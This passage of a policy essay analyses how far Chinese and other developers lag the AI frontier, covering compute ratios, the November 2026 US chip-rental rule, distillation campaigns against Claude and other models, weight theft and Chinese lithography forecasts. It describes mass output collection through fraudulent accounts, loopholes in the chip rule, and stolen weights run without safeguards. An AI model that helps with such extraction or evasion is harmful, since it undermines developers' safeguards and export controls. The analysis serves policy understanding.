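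Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total gain of 3,360x by 2023, or about 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from these two changes. A developer using 10¹⁶ operations might have gained only 20x over the whole period. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones. Small developers may also find it harder to discover methods that work best at large scale, since these can look unimpressive in small experiments.

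In the extreme case, algorithms would improve only because developers trained larger models. A follower would then have to match the compute the leader once used, and the lag would be ln k / ln c, or 17 months with k = 10 and c = 5. China's measured lag is less than half as long, so the extreme case doesn't describe China.

Other reasons also limit how directly the finding applies to Chinese companies. They already train transformers on a large scale, so they have most of the benefit. The gap that the experiments describe is wider between an American company and a university, or a state with a few thousand chips, than between American and Chinese companies. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, and the totals depend on a long extrapolation. A conference version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reported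 a total of 6,930x, about twice the current figure, though the share that depends on scale was almost the same. The study also stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

### Inventing and copying with a tenth of the compute

In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference by using its compute more efficiently. It could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or learn from the outputs of their models. These approaches would narrow the gap only if they helped the company with less compute more than they helped the leaders.

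Epoch AI thinks having less compute is more likely to slow a company's innovation than to speed it up. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so the leaders can test more ideas and check whether they still work at scale. The leaders also pay more, with early-career researchers earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI developed the transformer, scaling laws (the rules that relate compute to performance) and reasoning models. Still, scarcity may make people inventive. DeepSeek developed a more efficient way for models to handle long texts and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute, and a company with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails.

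Copying an advance is easier than making it first, and it helps a great deal to know that the advance is possible. DeepMind published only limited information about AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, yet a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other developers built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek-R1, took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, though the o1 figure is speculative.

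Even so, Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap. A company that understood a new method on the day it came out would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved on. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests they can't simply copy finished recipes. Methods also spread in both directions. American companies read Chinese papers, and rivals can easily study open-weight models.

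These examples are better evidence about how quickly followers can copy a single breakthrough than about how quickly they can match steady progress. AlphaFold 2 was one program with a clear goal, and the academic team that reproduced it didn't also have to reproduce its successors. A frontier language model depends on hundreds of small decisions about data and training, many of which never become public. A follower can probably copy each large advance within a year and still lack much of what makes the leader's models better.

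Epoch AI thinks the last factor, distillation, helps the most. It guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. That would be enough to explain why Chinese developers have performed as if they had a quarter of the leader's compute.

### When the two sides grow at different rates

So far we have assumed that the leader and follower grow equally fast. Suppose instead that the leader's compute grows 5x a year and the follower's 3x, while both improve their algorithms 2.5x a year. The leader's effective compute then grows 12.5x a year and the follower's 7.5x. If k starts at 10, the calendar lag starts at 11 months and grows by about two and a half months a year. The forward lag starts at 14 months.

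AI that does AI research could separate the growth rates further. Tadepalli models a company in which AI systems do some research tasks and people do the rest. The amount of AI labour depends on how many chips the company has for running models and how efficiently the models use them. With chips and staff fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency at least doubles with each doubling of cumulative research and AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough to keep them from becoming a bottleneck.

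His central estimate is that each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is only just enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, which could slow progress.

If AI research works this way, a follower with a tenth of the chips has a tenth as many automated researchers, even if its model is equally good. Its progress would be less than ten times slower, because large numbers of researchers duplicate some of each other's work. But the leader's algorithms would improve faster than the follower's, and the lag would grow unless the follower could copy the results. Epoch AI also expects this could widen the capability gap even if the ratio of compute stayed the same. Chips would then matter more to the follower once the leader had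 automated its research, which makes chip controls more important for people with short timelines.

### The restrictions of November 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still get round the restrictions by renting the same chips in other countries. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule intended to stop this. It took effect on 19 November.

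According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of a chip's power. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) converts this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s.

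That is very little for training, since 750 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. The limit applies to the total that a data centre provides to all such companies, and networked data centres that work as one count as one. Data centres that already provided more than this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future access to American chips.

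The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States. Morrison Foerster reports that the government cited the risk of diversion. A policy aimed at China will therefore make it harder for these five trailing states to get chips.

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters described its consequences for two of the leading Chinese developers, citing unnamed sources. According to the story, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but missed that date partly because American companies had made their models harder to distil. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but one source said the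 new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters.

Moonshot AI is more exposed because it rents computing power abroad to train its models. KIberblick cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips overseas were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but it expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas access, which would delay Kimi K4 until around the middle of 2027. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, adds that the company is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has already switched on part of its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

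Larger companies are affected too. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent said in November its next model would be late, and that Alibaba expects its cloud growth to slow over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028.

If Moonshot's release interval doubled but its new models came as close to the frontier as before, the average time since its last release would rise from three months to six, adding three months to its average lag. The formula gives a similar answer. If the interval doubles because training takes twice as long, Moonshot has lost about half its compute, which adds a little over three months. Both calculations assume a single loss. If Moonshot's compute also grew more slowly from then on, its lag would keep increasing.

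China as a whole might lose less than Moonshot, because the country's lag depends on whichever developer is best. Another company with more chips inside China could take Moonshot's place. The rule came too late to explain why Chinese models had fallen further behind on the Artificial Analysis index by early December. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out before the rule existed, and MiniMax released M4 only two weeks after the rule took effect, so most of M4's training must have happened earlier. Any effect on Chinese models should appear in 2027.

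### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers have found ways round American controls. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within about five months of the frontier almost four years after the first restrictions, with the help of chips that the company could legally use without importing them. Others have worked through intermediaries. A company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, according to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times.

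Renting computing power abroad could explain much of the difference between China's predicted and measured lags. If, for illustration, Chinese companies rented a quarter of the 18% of AI computing power that is outside the two countries, their share would rise from 10% to 14.5%, k would fall from 7 to 5, and the predicted lag would fall from nine months to under eight. Smuggled chips would lower k further, but they are hard to count. American companies also use chips abroad, which would raise k.

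The new rule has some gaps. An exporter needs a licence only if it knows how the data centre will use the chips, so a Chinese customer could use a local company to conceal its involvement. A developer could also spread smaller jobs over many data centres that stay below the threshold. This would work for experiments and serving customers, but not for a large training run, which needs thousands of chips working closely together. The government may also grant licences. Using data centres in Europe would not legally avoid the rule, because it applies to American chips wherever they are.

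Early signs suggest that data centres are taking the rule seriously. The Business Times reports that operators in Asia have approached American customers to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November, though a few weeks of prices aren't enough to establish that the rule caused the fall. Alibaba's forecast of slower growth also suggests that a company with money and contacts abroad doesn't expect to get round the controls easily.

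If China lost half its compute, its lag would grow by only about three months. The larger danger for Chinese developers is that their compute will keep growing more slowly than the Americans' for several years. In April, before the new rule, Epoch AI already thought the gap between the two countries was unlikely to narrow much within two to three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production quickly. It was much less sure about the period after that.

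## Catching up by distillation and theft

A developer that can't get enough chips can still reduce its lag behind the leader by training its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, which is called distillation, or by stealing the leader's model. Distillation seems to take a few months off China's lag. Theft could cut a lag of years to almost nothing, but the lag would start growing again right away.

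### How distillation works

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. Google researchers introduced distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. (Helen Toner runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.) In the original form, developers train a small model, the student, to match the probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. If the teacher gives token w the probability q(w) and the student gives it p(w), training reduces the sum

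−Σ q(w) log p(w),

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

A teacher model's probabilities contain more information than its answer. Suppose the teacher completes "The fever is probably caused by" with influenza 60% of the time, malaria 25% and dengue 15%. A student model trained on those probabilities learns all three possible causes from one example.

A rival who pays for access to a closed model usually gets only the finished text, such as the single word "influenza". It can then train the student only to make that word more likely, by reducing −log p(influenza). Over many answers to the same question, the average of this loss approaches the sum above, provided the teacher picks words in proportion to their probabilities. The student can therefore learn the same thing from text, but it needs more examples. Epoch AI notes that only the original form is distillation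 in the strict sense, but most people now use the word for both.

The teacher can also act as a judge. The student writes several answers to a problem, the teacher scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude models this way. The teacher's ability limits the student less with this method than when the student copies the teacher's answers, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. But the student's developer needs enough chips to generate all the attempts.

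Distillation is an ordinary technique. Google makes its cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics often distil commercial models for research. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model when the competitor's terms forbid it.

### What the student learns

Epoch AI's April essay gives results for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and for the student models DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The results cover AIME and MATH, which are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

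| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, even the smallest student kept 86% of the teacher's score. On GPQA it scored 33.8%, while guessing among the four options would score 25%. A likely reason is that science questions require many facts, and a small model has less room to store them. OpenAI's "mini" models also often do badly on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge.

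The transfer took 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens. According to Toner, a frontier model's training data is several trillion words, so the transfer used well under 1% of that amount. But the students were already working language models, whose earlier training somebody had paid for.

Teaching a model a narrow skill can take even less data. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for a November story, published on AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because it gets repeated use out of one expensive query.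 An earlier Reuters review, published on AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found military researchers also training models on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Distillation can't transfer skills that the teacher model never shows. The Decoder suggests that this is why Kimi K3 did so much worse on hacking tests than on general benchmarks. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers to them would be rare in any data collected from Claude. If this is right, the handicap didn't last, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were both much better at hacking. The most likely explanation is that the Chinese developers trained those skills themselves. Epoch AI thinks they have to do a good deal of their own training anyway, because models learn to reason across many kinds of task mainly by large-scale trial and error.

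### How much compute it saves

Epoch AI finds that distilling R1 reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. Epoch AI doesn't put much trust in either figure, because they differ so widely and each depends on a single benchmark.

Broader comparisons show smaller savings. The open model Olmo 3 did better than the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method, so it saved sixfold at most. OpenAI's mini models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of comparisons. Olmo's saving is in data and OpenAI's is in parameters, and neither converts directly into a saving in compute. Mainly from these two examples, Epoch AI guesses that distillation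 gives a several-fold saving, but less than tenfold, if the student has to keep broad abilities. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep them.

Under the lag formula, if distillation makes a follower's compute go s times as far, it shortens the lag by ln s / ln g years, where g is the yearly growth in effective compute, about 12.5. A twofold gain shortens the lag by 3.3 months, and a fivefold gain by 7.6. With gains in that range, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about three to eight months behind instead of 11.

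An estimate from inside a Chinese company falls in the same range. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), DeepSeek's researchers calculated in October that their lag would grow from 3–6 months to nine if they lost distillation completely. An extra three to six months corresponds to s between 1.9 and 3.5. The newspaper doesn't explain how it learned of the calculation, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring. The ratio of American to Chinese chips also predicts a nine-month lag without any distillation.

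### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's outputs through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Just Security recounts that OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee earlier in February. None of the three companies had publicly answered Anthropic when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

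MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could be a great deal of data. Assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange, Epoch AI estimates that 10 million exchanges would contain 100 billion tokens, 25 times as much as the R1 transfer. It agrees with the researcher Nathan Lambert that this much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. Even if the average exchange was only 1,000 tokens long, MiniMax would have collected about three times as much as the R1 transfer used.

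The reported totals then grew quickly. In June Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba. By September, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026), it had counted nearly 200 million across five campaigns, 151 million of them linked to Alibaba.

The US government took up the accusation the same month, when the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

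Some details in the agencies' advisory are questionable. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek may have used those models for later versions of V3. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gave away. Several companies' records support the main charge, but these problems are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly which model was used to train which.

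Chinese officials defended distillation in July, when the US Commerce Department raised it at a meeting in Chengdu. According to a US official who spoke to Reuters, they called it a standard way of developing AI and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The official also said the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, telling Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner largely agrees with them and thinks distillation is unlikely to be even the primary factor.

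The timing favours Toner's side. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington policy group, uses Epoch AI's index to put the gap between the two countries at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 that November. The agencies date the campaigns from mid-2025 or later for every company except DeepSeek, so most of the narrowing came before most of the campaigns they describe. The heaviest users of Claude haven't had the best models either. Anthropic attributed nearly four times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to Moonshot in February, yet Moonshot's models were stronger for most of the year. Both points depend on what the American companies detected, and their figures would miss earlier or better-hidden copying. SCSP concludes that benchmark scores can't separate distillation from real advances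 in Chinese engineering.

If DeepSeek's estimate is about right, Chinese developers would still be less than a year behind without distillation. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that they depend on it more than on anything else.

### Efforts to block it

Anthropic now uses classifiers to look for signs of large-scale collection, shares what it finds with other laboratories and cloud companies, and vets some kinds of customers more strictly. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. The three US agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. As Toner points out, such measures will sometimes affect legitimate customers, so a company that defends itself too aggressively loses business to its competitors.

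In May, Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the government's plan would worry Chinese laboratories, but by November they had some reason to worry. Constantin, citing a Reuters story, reports that stronger defences at American companies had helped to delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, and that Moonshot had started distilling Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out.

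Moonshot's move also shows the limits of blocking. A distiller needs only one good teacher model, so the defences of the most careful company matter less than those of the least careful one with a strong model. Blocking works much better if all the leading companies do it, which is why both Anthropic and the agencies put so much weight on sharing information.

Nobody has measured the effect on the lag. It can't be inferred from the rise in exchanges from 16 million to nearly 200 million, because either more copying or better detection would raise the count. The gap on the Artificial Analysis index has grown since October, as one would expect if the blocks were working, but the timing of releases could explain part of the growth.

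### Whether distillation defeats the lag

The objection to premise 2 is that followers can always copy the leader cheaply, so no lag can last. Kimi K3 is a good test of this because the US agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5. K3 came out only 37 days after Fable 5 became public. A training run takes perhaps three months, so any data Moonshot collected after Fable 5's release could have gone only into the last stages of K3's training.

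Anthropic's staff, however, had been using a model about as capable as Fable 5 since February. Even a perfect copy of Fable 5 released on the same day as K3 would have come 142 days after they started using that model. K3 was also weaker than Fable 5, scoring 158 to Fable 5's 163 in SCSP's comparison.

Anthropic's delay in releasing the model accounts for 105 of those 142 days. A company whose model could automate AI research would have more reason to wait, because it could use the model to pull further ahead while nobody outside could learn from it. If it kept the model to itself for 12 months, a 12-month decision period would end before a distiller could begin. AI companies do have some reason to release sooner, since they need paying customers to fund their chips. Still, distillation works best while the leaders are selling access to all their models, and it would be least reliable around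 the arrival of transformative AI, when the lag matters most.

A follower that trains on text from the leader's model also needs an advance of its own, such as better algorithms or more reinforcement learning, to overtake the leader. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

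In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish between the abilities Chinese developers get from their own chips, people and data and those they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. If American companies slowed down to work on safety, a distiller could keep closing in on the last model it had access to, but after that it would have only its own resources. China could therefore take much longer to catch up with a leader that stopped than its present lag suggests.

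### A trailing state with few chips

The copying itself takes little compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training a 32-billion-parameter student on 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, which a single H100 could do in about three weeks. A much larger job, with 100 billion tokens and a student that uses 55 billion parameters per token, would take 1,000 H100s about a day. At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, the data for the larger job would cost $2 million, which many trailing states could afford.

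Trailing states would gain less from distillation than Chinese companies do. A trailing state would need a good student model, and the obvious choice is the best open-weight one. If that model is Chinese, its developer may already have trained it on outputs from the same American models, so the state would be paying to teach it much of what it had already learned. To get much further, the state would need large-scale reinforcement learning, which takes far more chips because the student has to attempt each task many times. Anthropic argues that illicit distillation at scale requires advanced chips. That seems doubtful when the student simply copies the teacher model's outputs, but plausible when the teacher grades the student's attempts.

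A state can also distil an open-weight model. Because it holds the weights, it can use the original form of distillation, which trains the student on all of the teacher's output probabilities. The student needs less computing power to run, so a ministry with a few dozen chips might well prefer one that keeps most of the teacher's ability in mathematics. But the student will generally be no better than a model the state could already download, so distillation brings the state no nearer the frontier.

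Companies in trailing states also have more to lose than Chinese companies if they are caught distilling Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese company gives up little when Anthropic bans it. A French or Korean company could lose a service that it and its customers rely on. Every company that Anthropic and the US agencies have named is Chinese.

### Stealing the weights

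Stealing a model's weights avoids all these limits, because the thief has the model itself. Toner explains that a leading model's weights are a file of probably several terabytes, which makes them difficult but possible to steal. A thief would get the model's full capabilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. The thief could also modify the model, build on it and run it without the developer's safeguards.

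How much this helps depends on when it happens. Suppose a state whose laboratories are 24 months behind steals a model that the leader finished two months ago. Its lag immediately drops to two months. The lag then grows by a day every day, and without further help the state's own laboratories would need another 22 months to train anything as good. If the theft happened a year before transformative AI arrived, the state could be more than a year behind again when it arrived. But if the state stole the transformative model three months after the leader finished it, L would be three months, well inside a 12-month decision period.

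The three cases Toner describes involve other secrets. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of economic espionage for taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories. These cases show that determined people can get valuable secrets out of AI companies and their suppliers. None of them shows that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights, but a company might not know about such a theft, or might not announce it.

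The security assessment Toner cites is a 2024 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It found many areas where frontier companies could improve their security immediately, and concluded that resisting more sophisticated attackers would take large investments over a longer period. State hackers are among the most sophisticated. The companies have had more than two years to act on the study, but attackers now have tools that didn't exist in 2024, such as open-weight models that can build working attacks from published software fixes.

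A thief who stole a model's weights would still not know how to build the next model. Toner distinguishes the weights from "algorithmic secrets", the unpublished methods and know-how behind a model. These can be as short as a sentence, and departing researchers often take them to their next job. Each theft of such secrets would help less than stealing the weights, but the benefit would last longer. Slow copying of methods adds only two or three months to the lag of a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute.

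A thief would also need chips to run the model. With a thousand H100s, a hacking unit or weapons laboratory could run enough copies to be dangerous, but a leader with a million chips could run a thousand times as many and use most of them to develop the next model. North Korea might be able to steal a frontier model, but it couldn't use it to compete at the frontier. China could do much more with stolen weights than any trailing state, because it has far more chips and has developers who could train the model further.

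## What longer timelines would change

If transformative AI takes ten years or more, China could take the lead from the United States, a third state could reach the frontier, or trailing states in general could move closer to the leader. A Chinese lead would be a reason to move governance effort from Washington to Beijing, but not to look beyond the two capitals. Either of the other two changes would weaken the case for concentrating on the United States and China. There is perhaps a 25% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2037 or never, and how much states' relative positions change by then depends mostly on chips.

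### Chinese chips made with Chinese tools

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million that are each several times more powerful. Measured in H100 equivalents, Nvidia's output will be 23 million and Huawei's 880,000, a ratio of about 26 to 1. If China had only its own chips and that ratio held for all the chips installed in the United States and China, the lag formula would put China about 15 months behind, compared with nine months based on the present stock of chips.

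The immediate shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and supply it with data. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign memory before American controls took effect, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so its total computing power is nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 Nvidia would have only 11 times as much memory but 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a total about 100 times Huawei's.

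Even in Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, fewer than Nvidia is making now. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* disputes how serious China's memory problem is and puts China one generation behind, while Epoch AI puts it two behind. But the main problem in Epoch AI's forecast is how much memory China can make, and a company can match an older design long before it matches the production volume.

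The longer-term limit is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print a circuit's pattern on silicon. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines focus the light through water, and chipmakers can use them to make 7 nm-class chips by exposing the same layer several times. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print finer patterns, but only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls have kept them out of China.

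In June 2026 the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* estimated when China could replace these imports. It takes the year China reached a given stage and adds the time ASML and its customers needed to get from that stage to a later one. For example, a Chinese prototype from 2025 resembled ASML's machines of 2007. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, began commercial 7 nm production 11 years later, in 2018, which gives 2036 for China.

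| Large-scale commercial production | Basis | Calculation | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm chips with Chinese DUV machines | History of the whole industry | 2002 + 30 to 2011 + 27 | 2032–2038 |
| 7 nm chips with Chinese DUV machines | Comparable ASML machines | 2025 + 8 to 2025 + 11 | 2033–2036 |
| 5 nm chips with Chinese EUV machines | History of the whole industry | 2015 + 23 to 2021 + 23 | 2038–2044 |
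| 5 nm chips with Chinese EUV machines | Comparable ASML machines | 2025 + 12 to 2025 + 14 | 2037–2039 |

A month later, ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day on news that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started mass-producing immersion DUV machines. The news weakens the forecast less than the headline suggests, although *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented it as a blow. According to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), the first five machines belong to a 28 nm programme and chipmakers are still testing them. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares China's output of five a year with ASML's 130. If the new machines are as good as the model ASML shipped in 2009, the AI Futures Project's method gives 2032 to 2035, about a year earlier than before.

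The investment bank UBS is more optimistic about DUV. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that UBS expects high-volume production of the machines between 2028 and 2031, though making the machines in volume is easier than making 7 nm chips with them. UBS thinks Chinese EUV machines are unlikely within a decade.

Some projected dates for Chinese EUV machines are much earlier. TechSpot reports an official Chinese target of 2028 for working chips from a prototype in Shenzhen, although people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March that China would have "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML had pre-commercial machines from 2006, but its customers didn't use EUV for commercial production until 2019, so a Chinese prototype could make chips in 2030 and still be a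 decade away from mass production.

The Shanghai startup Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source in October and promised to commercialise it in three to five years. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) gives its power as 15 watts, while commercial machines use several hundred. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable machine within a decade.

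China has some advantages that ASML lacked. It knows which approaches worked, it has hired former ASML engineers, and its main state chip fund has $48 billion to invest. But ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, many of them the best in the world at what they do. Chinese companies have less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive chemicals that even DUV machines need. AI could also speed up the engineering, but probably less if transformative AI arrives late, because AI that was very good at research would tend to make it arrive sooner.

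Huawei hopes to work around its lack of EUV machines by stacking two layers of circuits, and plans its first AI chip of this kind for 2030. But both layers have to work. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's phone dies, pieces of silicon measuring 137 mm², have no fatal defect. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work (0.7^(800/137)), and fewer than 2% of two-layer stacks. For 400 mm² dies, about the size in Huawei's current AI chips, the figures are 35% and 12%. Nvidia expects to start stacking denser circuits in 2028.

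Analysts disagree even about single layers, such as chipmaking. In March, TechInsights judged in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that the newest process at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would not be viable for data-centre chips because too few of them would work. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei is already using that process for its AI chips and that it has made the dies smaller so that more of them work.

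On a ten-year timeline, China would probably be able to make its own DUV lithography machines, but not EUV ones. Having its own DUV machines would protect its chip production from further export controls. To overtake the United States, China would also have to make up for its weaker chips with far more of them, plenty of electricity and better algorithms. It could do this by the late 2030s, but only if present trends change.

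### New suppliers and migrating researchers

A trailing state that can't get Nvidia's chips might buy from another supplier. Chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan can buy ASML's EUV machines, so a new supplier there would not have to wait for anyone to develop an alternative. It would still need several years to start production. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A company that decided to build now could have chips to sell in the early 2030s.

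But American export rules also cover many chips that foreign companies make with American technology, so switching to a supplier in an allied country might not free the buyer from those rules. Buying Chinese chips would, but China has none to spare. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that SMIC is working at 98% of capacity and that DeepSeek and other buyers wait more than a year for the latest chips. Large Chinese exports before the early 2030s seem unlikely, unless Futurum is right about how quickly the memory shortage will end.

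Researchers can move much faster than factories, and a few can make a great difference. Liang Mong Song worked at TSMC and Samsung before he joined SMIC in 2017, and he and the engineers he brought with him turned it into a major chipmaker. People on China's EUV project told Reuters that their prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. In a 2021 survey, seven semiconductor experts rated skilled people about as important to China's toolmakers as investment, blueprints and access to equipment combined.

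Researchers moving between countries could make a difference to AI models within a year or two, but a longer timeline would also give countries time to train new researchers. Epoch AI doubts that the current movement of researchers favours trailing countries. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and Epoch AI thinks higher pay is part of the reason. Those who did leave would also need to go somewhere with enough chips for their experiments.

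### A third frontier state

The estimate for a frontier programme run by allied democracies is $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. Five American technology companies are together spending more than $700 billion in 2026, or about $140 billion each, so the coalition would nearly match the average company. If American spending grew by an illustrative 30% a year, the average would reach $400 billion in 2030, about three times the coalition's annual budget. The lag formula gives a little under six months for a threefold shortage, plus two or three months for copying methods.

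A coalition that began in 2027 could therefore come within a year of the frontier in the early 2030s if it hired the right people and the United States kept selling it chips. Brookings thinks no coalition of middle powers could realistically approach American spending. That is a strong reason to doubt that a coalition could match all five companies, but it would need to keep up with only one.

Catching up would be much harder for one country or region alone. The dates below are rough judgements based on money, chips and current lags, and on the assumption that each government makes frontier AI a national priority.

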